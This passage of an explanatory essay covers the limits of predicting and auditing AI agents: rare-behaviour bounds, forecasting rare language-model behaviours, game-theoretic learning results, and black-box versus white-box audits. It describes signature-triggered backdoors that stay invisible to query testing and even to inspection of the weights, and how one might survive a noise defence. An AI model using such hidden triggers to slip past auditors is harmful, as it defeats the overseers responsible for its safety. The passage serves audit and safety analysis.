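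Using a secret key to choose between equally good options doesn't hurt an agent's performance, as when a guard can patrol either of two equally valuable sites. A planted trigger also has little effect on performance, because the agent behaves normally until someone uses the key. Its ordinary behaviour is therefore as easy to predict as before. The possibility of a backdoor matters to someone responsible for a negotiator's safety, but not to a rival who only wants to know how the negotiator will respond to a normal offer.

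### Rare behaviour and the 3/n bound

Some behaviour is missing from a record simply because it is rare. If a target does something on a fraction p of queries, independently each time, the chance of not seeing it in n queries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If the behaviour never appears in 10,000 queries, it could still occur in up to 3 of every 10,000. A service that handles 10 million requests a day could then produce it up to 3,000 times daily. To lower the bound to one in a million, a tester needs about three million queries in which the behaviour never appears.

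The bound applies only to queries drawn the same way as the test queries. If users ask different questions from the testers, the rate may be much higher. The bound also doesn't protect against a planted trigger, which almost never appears in ordinary queries but which someone with the key can insert at any time.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extracts more information from each test query by estimating its *elicitation probability*, the chance that the query produces the behaviour. A tester may be able to estimate this even when it is tiny, for example from the probabilities that the model gives to the words of a harmful answer. The largest elicitation probability in a sample tends to rise as the sample grows. The paper fits this trend with extreme-value statistics, which engineers also use to estimate the size of rare floods from records of smaller ones. Its forecasts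 cover up to a thousand times more queries than it tested.

In a simplified example, the worst of 100 queries has a one in a million chance of eliciting the behaviour, the worst of 1,000 has a one in 100,000 chance, and the worst of 10,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The tester will probably not see the behaviour in these 10,000 queries. But if the trend continues, the worst of 10 million queries will produce it one time in ten.

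The forecast depends on the trend continuing, on future queries resembling the test queries, and on the tester knowing which behaviour to look for. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* acknowledges that it does not yet check how well its statistical curves fit or give margins of uncertainty. It suggests updating the forecasts during deployment and actively searching for queries that produce the behaviour. Neither would reveal a signature-based backdoor, because every query without a valid signature has practically zero probability of triggering it, so there is no rising trend to extrapolate.

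### When two players learn about each other

Planted triggers and rare behaviours are already part of the policy before the modeller starts looking. When two agents learn about each other, each one's next move depends on what it has learned from the other's moves, so a prediction can fail because the modeller acted on it.

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, show when such players can learn to predict each other. Each player starts with a belief about which strategy the other will use for the whole repeated game, and updates it by Bayes' rule. The players can learn to predict each other if each belief contains a *grain of truth*, meaning it gives the other player's real strategy a positive probability, however small. The full condition is slightly weaker and requires only that every event with positive probability under the real strategies also has positive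 probability under each player's belief.

If this holds, each player's predictions become accurate along the path the game actually takes. If the players also choose best responses to their beliefs, play comes to resemble a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Their predictions of behaviour in situations the game never reaches can stay wrong forever.

Even a very small grain of truth can be enough to limit prediction errors. If a belief gives the real strategy probability w, a standard result in information theory limits the total expected error of its predictions, measured by relative entropy, to ln(1/w). In a game with two moves, each round where the predicted probability is off by at least ε adds at least 2ε² to this total. If w is one in a million and ε is 0.1, there are at most about 690 such rounds on average, even if the game never ends,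 but they may come late.

### A strategy missing from the list

It is hard for both players' beliefs to contain a grain of truth if both play optimally. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) proves that in many repeated games, each player will choose a strategy that the other had ruled out.

In a 1996 draft of the paper, Nachbar gives an example in which two players repeatedly play matching pennies. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Each thinks the other might always play heads, always play tails, or toss a fair coin every round. The natural best response is to watch the other player's first move and expect it to continue.

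Suppose the first player opens with heads and the second with tails. The first now expects tails and plays tails to match it. The second expects heads, so it plays tails again, and the first player wins this round and every later one. The second has now seen both heads and tails, so it rules out the two constant strategies and concludes that it faces a fair coin. Every move is equally good against a fair coin, so it has no reason to stop playing tails. It keeps losing, and it still expects heads half the time although its opponent will never play heads again. Whatever happens in the first round, one of the players gets stuck in this way.

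Each player used a strategy that was not on the other's list. Adding these strategies to the lists doesn't solve the problem, because the best response to a longer list is a more complicated strategy that isn't on the lists either. Nachbar proves this for any list that is *neutral*. Roughly, a neutral list doesn't depend on the payoffs, treats the players alike, includes trivial variations such as swapping heads and tails, and doesn't consist only of random strategies.

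A list of all possible strategies would include the best response, but no player could learn to predict every strategy on it. For any prediction method, there is an opponent that plays heads whenever the method gives heads a probability of 50% or less, and tails otherwise. Against this opponent, the method's probabilities are wrong by at least 50 percentage points in every round.

### Unknown payoffs

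Nachbar's result depends on what the players believe at the start. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) allows any beliefs and any method of learning, but assumes that the players don't know each other's exact payoffs. In its version of matching pennies, the players win prizes such as an ice cream or a milkshake, and neither knows how much the other likes each prize.

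Suppose the second player gets 1.1 for playing tails against heads and 1 for playing heads against tails, and loses 1 when the coins match. If it expects the first player to play heads with probability p, tails earns it 1.1p − (1 − p) on average and heads earns it (1 − p) − p. The two averages are equal only if p is 2/4.1, or about 0.488. For any other p, a perfectly rational player chooses one move with certainty.

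After ten rounds there are 4¹⁰ possible histories, about a million, so the second player can have at most that many different predictions. Its payoffs could be any numbers within a range, so there is zero chance that its prediction makes it exactly indifferent between its moves. The same is true of the first player. Both will therefore choose a definite move, and if both predict well, each will expect the other's move. But whichever player expects to lose will switch, which makes the other's prediction wrong.

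This argument covers players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young prove a similar result for players who care about the future. If the uncertainty about payoffs is small enough, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles close to a Nash equilibrium. The published abstract of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* claims only that someone predicts badly in a positive fraction of rounds, whereas a preprint claimed this for almost every round.

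### Objections to the impossibility results

Perfect rationality is a demanding assumption. If the second player expects heads with probability 0.49, playing tails every time earns it only 0.0045 a round more than tossing a fair coin. A player willing to forgo so little can randomise, and the argument from exact indifference no longer applies. In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, Foster and Young themselves study players who only roughly maximise their payoffs and who replace a theory about their opponent when it fails a test.

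Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, objects that Nachbar asks too much by requiring players to be able to predict every strategy on the list. They only need to be able to predict the ones that are optimal to play. With this weaker requirement, rational players can learn to reach equilibrium in an important class of games, including coordination games, where both gain by making compatible choices.

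Norman's result doesn't extend to games like matching pennies. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) builds on it to show that language-model agents will eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium if they update their beliefs like Bayesians and meet some further conditions. The proof excludes games in which every player does worse by announcing a fixed move than it can guarantee by playing at random. In matching pennies, a player who announces a move loses 1, while random play averages 0. Rock-paper-scissors is excluded for the same reason, so the guarantee doesn't cover some of the simplest games of pure conflict, where predicting an opponent is most obviously valuable.

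*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) identified a large class of strategies that does contain its own best responses, and Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues extended the approach in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). The class includes every strategy that a computer can carry out. The approach relies on a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. The oracle settles the players' beliefs about each other's beliefs in one consistent way that they all know. This is arguably a form of prior agreement, which Nachbar wanted to avoid. A computer can approximate the oracle ever more closely, but there is no way to compute how close the approximation is, so the solution is still far from practical.

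The impossibility results also apply only to the players. Foster and Young point out that an outside observer may still find regularities in their play. In matching pennies, for example, two players who both use fictitious play will play heads and tails equally often in the long run. Nachbar notes that in some other games, such players repeat cycles that are obvious to an observer but that they never notice. A modeller doesn't disturb the pattern by watching, but may disturb it by betting on what it has learned.

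### One weakness or all of them

An adversary can benefit from finding one weakness, but an overseer, such as a regulator or a safety auditor, may need assurance that no serious weakness is left. Suppose an agent has 100 independent weaknesses. An adversary with a 5% chance of finding each one will find at least one 99.4% of the time, and an overseer with a 95% chance of finding each one will miss at least one just as often.

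An adversary can also ignore everything that doesn't help it. The two day traders who profited from Timber Hill's program needed to know only that small trades moved its prices as much as large ones. An overseer might also have wanted to know what the program would do in a market crash. Query access can therefore be enough to exploit an agent but not to show that it is safe.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need to do more than query a system. With access to its weights and internal calculations, auditors can search for failures more efficiently, study how the system reaches its answers, and train it further to see whether dangerous abilities emerge. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have information from outside the model, such as its code, its training data and the developer's own test results.

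Goldwasser and colleagues' results support this argument for wider access, but in their second construction even an auditor with all the weights and training data can't detect the backdoor. The bank could prevent the backdoor by checking how the company generated its random numbers, or by supplying them itself. It could also run the classifier on several copies of each application with random noise added and average the answers, which cancels the effect of small changes. But this makes the classifier less accurate, and a company that knows how much noise the bank adds may be able to design a backdoor that still works.

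*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least query access, and examines when auditors need more. Queries test the actual system, work on any type of model, and carry fewer risks for the owner than handing over the weights. This is a good case for starting with queries, and it is compatible with Casper and colleagues' conclusion.

The access an auditor needs depends on the question. To check whether a loan program rejects one group of ordinary applicants more often than another, an auditor can send it a few thousand representative applications and compare the rejection rates. To rule out a secret signal that gets any loan approved, the auditor would also have to examine how the company built the program.
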